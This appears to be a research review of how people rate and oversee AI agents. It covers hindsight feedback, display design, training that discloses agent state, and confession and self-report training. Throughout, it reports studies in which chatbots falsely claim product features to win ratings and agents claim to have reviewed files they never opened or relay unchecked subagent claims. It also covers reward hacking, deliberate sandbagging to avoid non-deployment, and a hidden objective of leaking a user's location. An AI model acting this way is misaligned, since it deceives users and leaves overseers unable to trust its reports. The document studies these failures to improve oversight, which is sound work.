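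Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. They noticed that some participants checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer without asking whether those actions were correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface (4.82 versus 3.64).

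One possible reason is the checklist's green check marks. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface marked it as met. Such a mark looks like an independent check, but it repeats the agent's claim instead of revealing the actual state.

People's confidence and accuracy can rise together. *AInimation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants estimated how many words or picture elements an AI system had added and removed. When an animation showed the change taking place, they were more confident, and their estimates were closer to the true number by about three elements on average. However, the animation showed the change itself, and counting changes is easier than judging whether an agent has done its job.

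An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that the content of a display matters. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the flowchart made the process look reasonable. Participants took 525 seconds per task with the list, compared with about 390 with either of the other designs. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

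Saving raters time is still valuable because reading raw records is slow. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants had 15 minutes per task to correct a group of agents and spent about 10 minutes reading messages before they tried a change. Raters who check runs faster can review more of them or examine each one more closely.

Selecting what to display can also hide things. The language model that chose pages for Zhang and colleagues missed 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. It was also instructed to leave out plans the agent had abandoned, since these did not support the final answer. But a rater may need to know about an abandoned attempt, like the failed installation in the CUDA example. An empty display can also be informative. One agent answered a question about a bar near a Philadelphia museum from what it called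 domain knowledge, without relying on any web page. When no evidence page is displayed, a user can see that the answer has no visible support.

None of these experiments tested code diffs or test results, and none used the participants' judgments to train an agent. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, when the agent could not find an aquarium's youth price, it often estimated one, and only half of the affected users noticed. As a rough calculation of how such judgments could affect training, suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if a rater accepts it and 0 if not, and raters accept 11 of every 24 wrong answers. A wrong guess then gets an average reward of 0.46. Training favours the guess unless admitting that the price couldn't be found gets a higher average reward.

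### An aircraft that reveals its position

Developers can also train an agent to act in ways that reveal its state. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) simulates an aircraft that has to stay near a point on the ground. A computer program tries to work out the aircraft's position and velocity from its steering commands alone. When the aircraft flies in a steady circle, its steering command is constant, so the commands do not reveal where it is.

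The researchers added a reward for making the observer's estimates accurate. Over 14,500 simulated flights, this cut the median position error by about three quarters, while the task reward at the 80th percentile fell only slightly, from 80.1 to 79.1. The flight paths looked almost the same, and the observer could use the small differences only because it knew the agent's exact policy and the physics of the aircraft. Human raters don't have that knowledge, so although the result shows that such training is possible, it doesn't show that it would help them.

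### Rating after the outcome

Some of the facts a rater needs do not exist yet when the agent finishes. If a chatbot recommends a television, the value of the advice depends on what the customer buys and whether it suits them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate such advice immediately must predict the outcome, and that the advice itself influences their prediction. Training on those ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

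On their scale for a customer's true utility, buying nothing is worth 0, and a product without the feature the customer needs is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase is worth 1. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on offer has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one is 8K, and the customer is 90% convinced, buying it appears to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so the false claim looks better than the truth at that point. When the television arrives, the customer finds that it isn't 8K and that the purchase is worth −1, which is 1 less than buying nothing.

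Liang and colleagues express this as two averages over the possible outcomes. The foresight value uses the customer's beliefs after the conversation, while the hindsight value uses beliefs that the conversation cannot influence. The two values differ much like observed and true return, with part of the hidden state in the future.

Waiting for real outcomes takes time and can expose people to harm, so the researchers simulate the outcomes. A customer, who may also be simulated, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a world model then generates the consequence, such as whether the television has the required resolution. An evaluator rates the service after seeing both the conversation and the outcome. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the chatbot's claims don't influence the outcome.

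The method has two versions. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns only part of what happened, as a real customer would. For example, someone who buys one of three televisions learns about that one but may never learn about the other two. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets all the information about the outcome.

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each conversation, only the chatbot, not the customer, had access to the features of three options. The language model Llama-3.1-70B served as both the evaluator and the world model, and the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. These are the shopping results for a chatbot based on the smaller Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction measured from −1 to 1.

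| Training method | When the evaluator rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | On the spot | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned nearly perfect ratings, but its customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the three did. Oracle hindsight brought satisfaction and utility even closer together. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in restaurant and course recommendations.

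The effect also appeared in other tasks. The researchers trained another chatbot, based on Llama-3-8B, only on shopping conversations and then tested it on HaluEval, which measures how well a model recognises made-up content. Its question-answering accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate ratings, but was 0.58 after training with hindsight.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people recruited online. Each participant looked for a product with a required feature, asked one of the two chatbots questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

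| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share with regrets | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have thought the chatbots equally good. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility.

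This is strong evidence that on-the-spot ratings can miss a large difference in quality. It is weaker evidence about hindsight feedback from people, because a language model produced all the ratings used in training. The chatbots also gave advice in short conversations and did not carry out long tasks.

### Outcomes that are wrong, late or missing

Simulated outcomes can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors are less harmful than a rater's mistaken predictions because they do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so training gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes. To test this, they replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, weaker one. True utility under reinforcement learning fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 that resulted from training on immediate ratings.

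The argument works for errors that affect all options equally. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and the world model predicts the wrong outcome 20% of the time. Suitable products then appear to be worth 0.6 on average and unsuitable ones −0.6, so training still favours the right recommendation, as it would for any error rate below 50%.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the world model always generates a good outcome for one brand, whatever its products are like, the chatbot gets a better rating whenever it steers a customer to that brand. The chatbot can benefit from these errors without being able to change them, because it influences which purchases the world model assesses. The shopping experiment was an easy test for the world model, since the main question was whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting the effects of a change to a company's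 software over the next year is much harder.

Other consequences appear too late. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees the first N steps after the interaction, everything later can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. The limit shrinks towards zero as N grows, which is the paper's theoretical case for hindsight.

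But N may have to be large. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, two policies can differ by at most 100. After 10 steps of hindsight, later events could still make a difference of 90. After 100 steps the figure is 36, and it takes about 500 steps to bring it below 1. A security flaw that an agent leaves in a program may do no harm for years, so a rater who saw only the first week's outcomes would judge the program sound. The proof covers only the outcomes that come after the N steps, not errors in simulating the earlier ones.

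Some losses never become visible. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information. If a chatbot talks a customer out of a product that would have been ideal, the customer never finds out and has no reason to lower the rating. Similarly, the agent in the NumPy example stops before the installation and gets credit for a success that never happened. Oracle hindsight could reveal the missed purchase, but only because the researchers knew the features of every product. For most real tasks, nobody has a complete list of what the agent could have done instead.

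### What the display leaves out

Even if everything raters see is accurate, training can still sacrifice what they aren't shown. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the formal argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world that depend on limited resources, and the agent's objective includes only some of those attributes. They derive conditions under which continuing to optimise the incomplete objective lowers the person's overall utility without limit.

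For example, suppose an agent has 10 hours to spend on a program. It spends x hours on features, which the tests display, and the remaining y hours on security, which raters can't see. Let the true value of the program be ln x + ln y, so each extra hour on either is worth less than the one before, and neglecting either completely is disastrous.

| Hours on features | Hours on security | Displayed value, ln x | True value, ln x + ln y |
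|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The displayed value rises with each row, so training moves the agent down the table. Between the last two rows, the displayed value rises by only 0.01 while the true value falls by 2.29. Raters here care about security as much as about features, but they cannot reward it.

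If nothing on display gives a clue about security, a rater who assumes that the agent neglected it takes the same amount off every row, so the order of the rows stays the same. Suspicion can change the order only if the rater can infer something about security from the display, for example by noticing that the agent completed an unusual number of features in the time it had.

The size of the loss depends on the task. If the true value is √x + √y, neglecting security completely would reduce it from 4.47 to 3.16, a serious but limited loss. There may be no loss if the displayed and hidden attributes don't compete for the same resources. The white lines, for example, probably took nothing away from other parts of the robot's task. But when a software agent has limited time, passing the displayed tests often competes with work that no test covers.

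Ratings given after the outcome have the same limitation. In the shopping experiment, true utility depended only on the required feature and the price. If hindsight training had led the chatbot to recommend televisions that met the requirement but broke after a year, neither the partial hindsight nor the utility measure would have reflected the breakdowns.

Adding a security check to the display would correct the example above, but it would also give the agent a reason to spend less time on whatever the display still omits, such as making the code easy to maintain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they keep updating the objective as the results come in. OpenAI's white lines were one such update. These updates have to come before neglect does lasting damage, and they require someone to look at more of the agent's work than the current display shows.

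## How accurate are agents' own reports of their work?

The easiest way to learn what an agent did is to ask it. A closing message that lists what the agent did and what it skipped takes a minute to read, and it can include facts that the display's designers didn't think to show. But the agent's rating depends on that message, and the rater often can't tell whether it is true.

Lang and colleagues leave self-reports out of their model, but their CUDA example can be extended to include them. Suppose the rater sees only a closing message, in which the agent can claim that a failed installation worked. A working installation is worth 10, a failure that the agent admits is worth −5, and a failure that it covers up is worth −6. If the rater believes a claim of success with probability t, the claim appears to be worth

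10t − 6(1 − t) = 16t − 6.

That is better than −5 whenever t is above 1/16, so the rater would have to be about 94% sure that the claim was false before the agent got a better rating for admitting the failure. But a rater that distrustful would also give an agent no more than −5 for reporting an installation that had worked, and training would stop rewarding successful installations.

Asking an agent for a report therefore helps only if something else keeps the report accurate. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents' reports are accurate by comparing them with the records of the agents' runs.

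### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a large collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240), and a plan for a software team's next work period (519).

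The prompts did not pressure the agents or encourage them to cut corners. They included a direct request for each agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that had read only some of the files could have disclosed this in one sentence. Every collection also fitted into the proprietary models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

Smyth and colleagues ran eight proprietary models in their developers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, leaving 1,140 runs.

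The test for whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. It counted a file as touched if at least one line that appeared in no other file reached the agent through a tool, even as a search result. Runs that touched every file were automatically labeled "all files touched". For the others, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message and saved report alongside a list of the files the agent had missed, then chose one of three verdicts. The verdict was "admission" if the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete, "omission" if it did not mention the gap, and "explicit overclaim" if it claimed to have read files in full, including at least one it had never touched. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims misleading.

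Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 622 of those runs, or 80.4%, the report was misleading.

| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
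| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The models misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but when its review was incomplete it usually didn't mention the gap. Opus 5 was never silent about a gap, but it made a false claim more often than it admitted the gap. Grok 4.6 would look like the most honest model in the table if only explicit overclaims were counted. Developers who penalised only false statements might therefore end up with agents that say less about what they skipped.

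In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent never saw the contents of 85 files. In one run, Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, said which ones, and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

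Even if every agent that touched all the files had also claimed to have read them, only 366 of the 775 claims of complete coverage (47%) would have been true, so a rater could not reasonably put more than 47% trust in such a claim. With payoffs like those in the CUDA example, a rater with that level of trust would still reward a false claim far more than an admission.

The lenient test makes the rates too low, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. In one run that passed the test, GPT-5.6-sol read 57% of the lines in the proofs and reported having read all 240. The rates could also be too high, because the researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files after simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results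 against that model. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, but this does not establish that human readers would agree with it.

### Work handed to subagents

Some agents can start subagents that each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 600 runs where the prompt required subagents and 600 where it forbade them. The counts of misleading reports below were calculated from the published rates.

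| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports did not fall. It rose in the Claude models and stayed close to 100% in the GPT models. But the total number of misleading reports fell by a third, which matters more to someone deciding whether to require subagents. The share rose because the number of reports admitting that a review was incomplete fell even faster, from 66 to 12.

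There are at least two possible reasons for that. Some agents that would have read only a sample and said so may now complete the review, which removes their honest reports from the incomplete group. Or the main agent may have believed subagents that claimed to have read more than they had. Anthropic acknowledged that this can happen in its system card for Opus 5, the document on testing that it published with the model. Smyth and colleagues quote the card as saying that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

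### What the incomplete reviews missed

The harm from an unread file depends on what it contains, so to measure that harm the researchers had planted one to four defects in each task, such as stored card numbers or a fraud alarm that triggered no action.

| Verdict on the run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Explicit overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
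| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Someone who relied on such a claim would have had no reason to check the work again.

Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where errors were generally harder to detect. An honest report is still useful because it tells the reader where to look, but it doesn't mean the work was better. This is a problem for hindsight feedback: if raters later learned which defects each review had caught and rated it on that alone, they would on average prefer reviews with explicit overclaims to those with admissions. To reward honest reports, they would have to rate the report separately from the work.

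An agent can also read a file without checking it. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. In a follow-up to the proof review, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on it. In the runs where it agreed, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found every step justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. A record of opened files would not expose this kind of false report.

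### Reports in ordinary software work

Researchers designed OverclaimBench's tasks to be demanding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead covers reports that developers received while working on their own projects, drawn from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or do not support it.

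To find out what such claims look like, the researchers started with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in an earlier study. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. An agent may back down even when it was right, but the researchers also checked each claim against the records and set aside 56 of the 395 claims because the records were inconclusive. The remaining 339 fall into four categories, and some belong to more than one.

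| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Calling a change done when it had not reached the requested place |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Reporting 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Naming a cause of silent audio that no test had isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Calling a new version healthy because of a check on the old one |

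In the first example, a user wanted changes added to a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it enters a project. The agent merged the changes, the code passed 225 tests, and the agent uploaded it and wrote "Done". But the agent had uploaded it to the main repository instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request was linked to. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

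Here the agent had done real work, and most of the evidence was genuine. A rater who saw the test results and the upload record could easily have accepted the report. Only showing the rater the pull request itself would have revealed the hidden fact. Agents in these cases often inferred a broad success from a narrower result, as this one did. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client for 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

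After a false claim was challenged, dealing with it took another 4.3 user messages on average and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in a random sample from other sessions, though the failing software may have caused much of this dissatisfaction.

The researchers also drew sessions at random, because cases that users noticed can't show how common unfaithful claims are. One author annotated 435 reports against the preceding records, and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.2%, and three or more in 57. Claims that the records could not settle did not count as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher. The sample covers public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the share may differ for company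 projects or other kinds of work.

Automatic checking worked fairly well on these reports. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra and the categories above to compare each claim with the trajectory. They tested it on 2,356 claims, about 484 of them unfaithful by the published rates. It caught 421 of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 42 of the 1,872 faithful ones. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 289 and wrongly flagged 78. The team that wrote the categories also made the annotations used to score the detector, so it may do less well by other people's standards. The detector also needs the full trajectory, so it does not make the report trustworthy by itself.

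### What users and developers notice

User complaints are another source of evidence, but they leave out false reports that nobody notices. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They sorted 6,623 such failures into 23 categories. Execution misrepresentation, in which an agent reports actions it never took, was the fourth largest, with 679 failures (10.3%). The three larger categories were running on without progress, ignoring instructions and departing from the agreed plan. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

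These shares describe what people post about. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, the number who had experienced each category was almost uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). The participants also rated severe failures as harder to notice, and execution misrepresentation was among those they considered both severe and hard to notice. These ratings reflect impressions and did not test detection, but they suggest that complaints are a poor guide to how often agents misreport their work. Participants commonly responded to misrepresentation by checking the agent's output by hand, which uses up much of the time that a self-report was supposed to save.

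Developers have also started to track the behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company looks for in coding traffic. Traffic from real use could give a better estimate of base rates than a benchmark. But the two labels may not cover the same conduct, and neither makes clear whether keeping quiet about unfinished work counts. In OverclaimBench, counting such silence raises Grok 4.6's rate from 9.8% to 75.6% of incomplete runs.

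### When an agent admits that it fell short

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 assignments to build, extend or improve other agents. They compared the coding agents' final reports with each agent's own records. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and in 3 of 19 reports on improvements to existing agents.

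All nine contradicted reports claimed the work was complete. No report that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. Nine reports are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the agent's incentives, because wrongly reporting a failure usually lowers its rating. A rater can therefore trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success, as long as admissions are not themselves rewarded, but training for honest reports would reward them.

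The rates of about 14% and 16% are much lower than the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found, but the studies applied different standards, so their figures don't establish a single base rate. Wang and colleagues counted only claims of completion that the records contradicted, while Yang and colleagues also counted wrong numbers, unsupported explanations and other errors. OverclaimBench counts omissions too, and by that standard 54.6% of all its runs were misleading.

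A report can also agree with the records and still overstate how well the product works. In eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases by the end of development, but these products averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. A coding agent that truthfully reported its sample score would have led the customer to expect a much better product. Some of the agents that the coding agents produced also misreported their own work. In 13 of 33 deliveries that extended an existing product, the new agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One declared its run complete although it left four of five required sections empty on every unseen case.

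### Why agents overclaim

None of these studies shows that an agent meant to mislead anyone. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with information the agent had already received, so lack of access can't explain a discrepancy, but confusion could. An agent may lose track of what it has read, or describe the document it expected to find. The effect on a rater can be the same whether the agent is confused or deceptive, but the cause may affect which remedy works. An agent that has lost track might correct its report after checking it against its own log, while one that has learned to sound complete might not.

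Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations based on training. In the first, the grader, human or automated, can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it, so an agent that discloses a gap scores lower than one that claims to have finished. This extends the problem that Lang and colleagues describe to what the agent writes. In the second, the grader makes no mistakes, but the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does what it reports, so training never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, when a task was long or tedious but claiming to have finished it still took little effort.

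The first explanation suggests giving graders better evidence, while the second suggests training on tasks that the agent sometimes fails to finish, so that accurate and inaccurate reports receive different scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. Both explanations predict more false claims on harder tasks, so this finding does not favour either one.

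Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI said its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to simulate the responses an agent gets from its tools began adding assurances of success to them. This raised its scores from a judge model without making the simulation more accurate. OpenAI later trained models to admit when a task was impossible, but the GPT-5.6 models it released afterward were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

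Little of this evidence is specific to human raters, since much of an agent's training reward may come from tests or other models. The experiment by Wen and colleagues did involve people, but it covered single answers, not reports of long runs. A direct test would train two copies of one agent on the same tasks. Raters would see only the final report for the first copy, while for the second they would also see which files the agent opened. If the first copy overclaimed more, the raters' limited view would be at least part of the cause.

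## Can a model be trained to disclose what it did?

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the agent about facts they can't see. For example, if the log doesn't show whether the CUDA installation failed, a rater could ask. But agents often misreport their work, so developers would have to train them to answer honestly, and the people scoring the answers still couldn't see the facts in question.

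Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in a 2021 report. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define it as designing a training strategy for producing a capable AI system that honestly reports its beliefs. A fact is latent for people who can't observe it directly. The system may know more about it than they do, even when both have the same data. In one of the paper's examples, a drone sends its operator all its camera and laser scanner data, but the operator can't interpret the laser data and so knows less than the drone about the shape and distance of objects.

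### Reporting beliefs or predicting verdicts

Suppose developers reward an agent for every answer that an evaluator judges correct. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator will consider most likely. (The 2021 report called it a "human simulator", but the evaluator can also be a program.) The two policies give the same answers wherever the evaluator knows the facts. But if a rater believes from a silent log that the agent stopped after installing the drivers, an honest agent reports the failed installation, while a simulator confirms the rater's belief.

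Honesty in this sense concerns belief and not fact. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes) for every other value y′,

where the probabilities are the agent's own. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy. When they wrongly report an offside and he accepts it, his call is honest but false. The gap closes for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question, because its best guess is then always right. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty in such an agent, provided the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

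### A separate reward for confessing

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method called confessions in December 2025. A month later, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explained the reasoning behind it and reported further results. Training has four steps:

1. The model carries out its task, and the usual tests or reward model score the result.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on what it has just done.
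3. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met and assesses whether its own answer met each one. It adds any uncertainties, conflicts or judgement calls.
4. A judge, itself a language model, scores the report for honesty and nothing else. This score cannot lower the reward for the task.

A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get a second reward for admitting it. The judge doesn't need to know the correct answers, so OpenAI could add this step to all its ordinary training tasks.

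When a single rating covered both the work and the closing message, a rater had to be about 94% sure that a claim of success was false before an admission earned a higher reward. With separate rewards, what the model confesses doesn't affect its task reward. If the judge accepts a true admission with probability a and a false denial with probability b, admitting the fault earns a higher expected reward whenever a > b. A judge that accepts 95% of true admissions meets this condition if it rejects more than 5% of false denials.

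Barak and colleagues expect a to exceed b because a model that cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one alleged fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. In their example, a genuine attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so cheating earns more reward for the task. An honest confession would still earn more reward than a false one if the judge could confirm it more than half the time, even if the false one also had a 50% chance of fooling the judge.

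An experiment in the original paper tested this with a deliberately weak judge, which graded both the model's texts and its confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences had prescribed numbers of words. Because the judge was bad at counting, the model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count was. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the texts, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end nearly all of them admitted the failures.

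*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes the December paper's rate of missed misconduct as low. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training, using tests unlike the training tasks. Each test defined one kind of misconduct, and a separate judge checked whether the confession gave that misconduct as the reason an objective failed, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed doubt about it, left it out or denied it.

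Training made little difference when no misconduct had occurred, because the model's reports were already mostly correct. When misconduct had occurred, the trained model more often named a failed objective and less often merely expressed doubt. That makes the report more useful to a rater, but it doesn't show that training made a dishonest model honest, because a model that checked its work more carefully would also express doubt less often.

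Results got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had information that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the confession admitted to wrong answers but didn't explain that the model had given them to stay below the limit. A rater who read such a confession would know the answers were wrong but could mistake a deliberate failure for an ordinary one.

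Confessions also fail more often when the model was confused about the task than when it knowingly broke a rule. An agent that has lost track of which files it opened does not know it has anything to confess. Because confessions follow a fixed format, a model may also answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Developers can also read the model's written reasoning, which Barak and colleagues consider complementary because it may reveal such problems. But written reasoning may become less useful for this purpose. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

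Confessions report misconduct after the fact. They don't make cheating less attractive, because the model keeps the reward it earned by cheating. Lowering the task reward whenever the model admits to cheating would undo the separation between the task reward and the confession reward. Suppose an accepted confession earns 1, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.5. The advantage of admitting the fault is then 0.45, so if the deduction from the task reward is any larger, the model has a higher expected reward for denying it. Developers can still use confessions to find and repair the tests that the model cheated on.

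### Learning from small mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on written examples instead of rewards. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and made two examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 examples, including the false answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

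The test was much harder than the training. In four tasks of 20 to 150 turns, the system prompt gave the model an objective and told it to keep it secret. In one, the model had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers ran each task 20 times with the secret objective and 20 times without it, then questioned the model about its objectives.

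The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 only if the model admits every hidden objective and never admits one it doesn't have. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, and false admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases. They also divided each objective into three details. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of these details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. When the prompt supplied an innocent objective as a cover story, the results stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

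A rater can learn from such an admission what the model was told to do, but not whether it did it. The trained model disclosed its instructions whether or not it had carried them out, and success rates on the hidden objectives ranged from 45% to 100%. Training didn't make it pursue those objectives less. The hidden facts were also unusually easy to report because they were in the prompt. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to objectives that a model acquires in training and might not be able to describe.

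The prompt demanded secrecy, so some of the improvement could also come from the model disobeying instructions. In a separate test, the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time after training, down from 72% before. Li and colleagues traced this drop to the training on false answers and thought it unlikely to be the main reason for the admissions.

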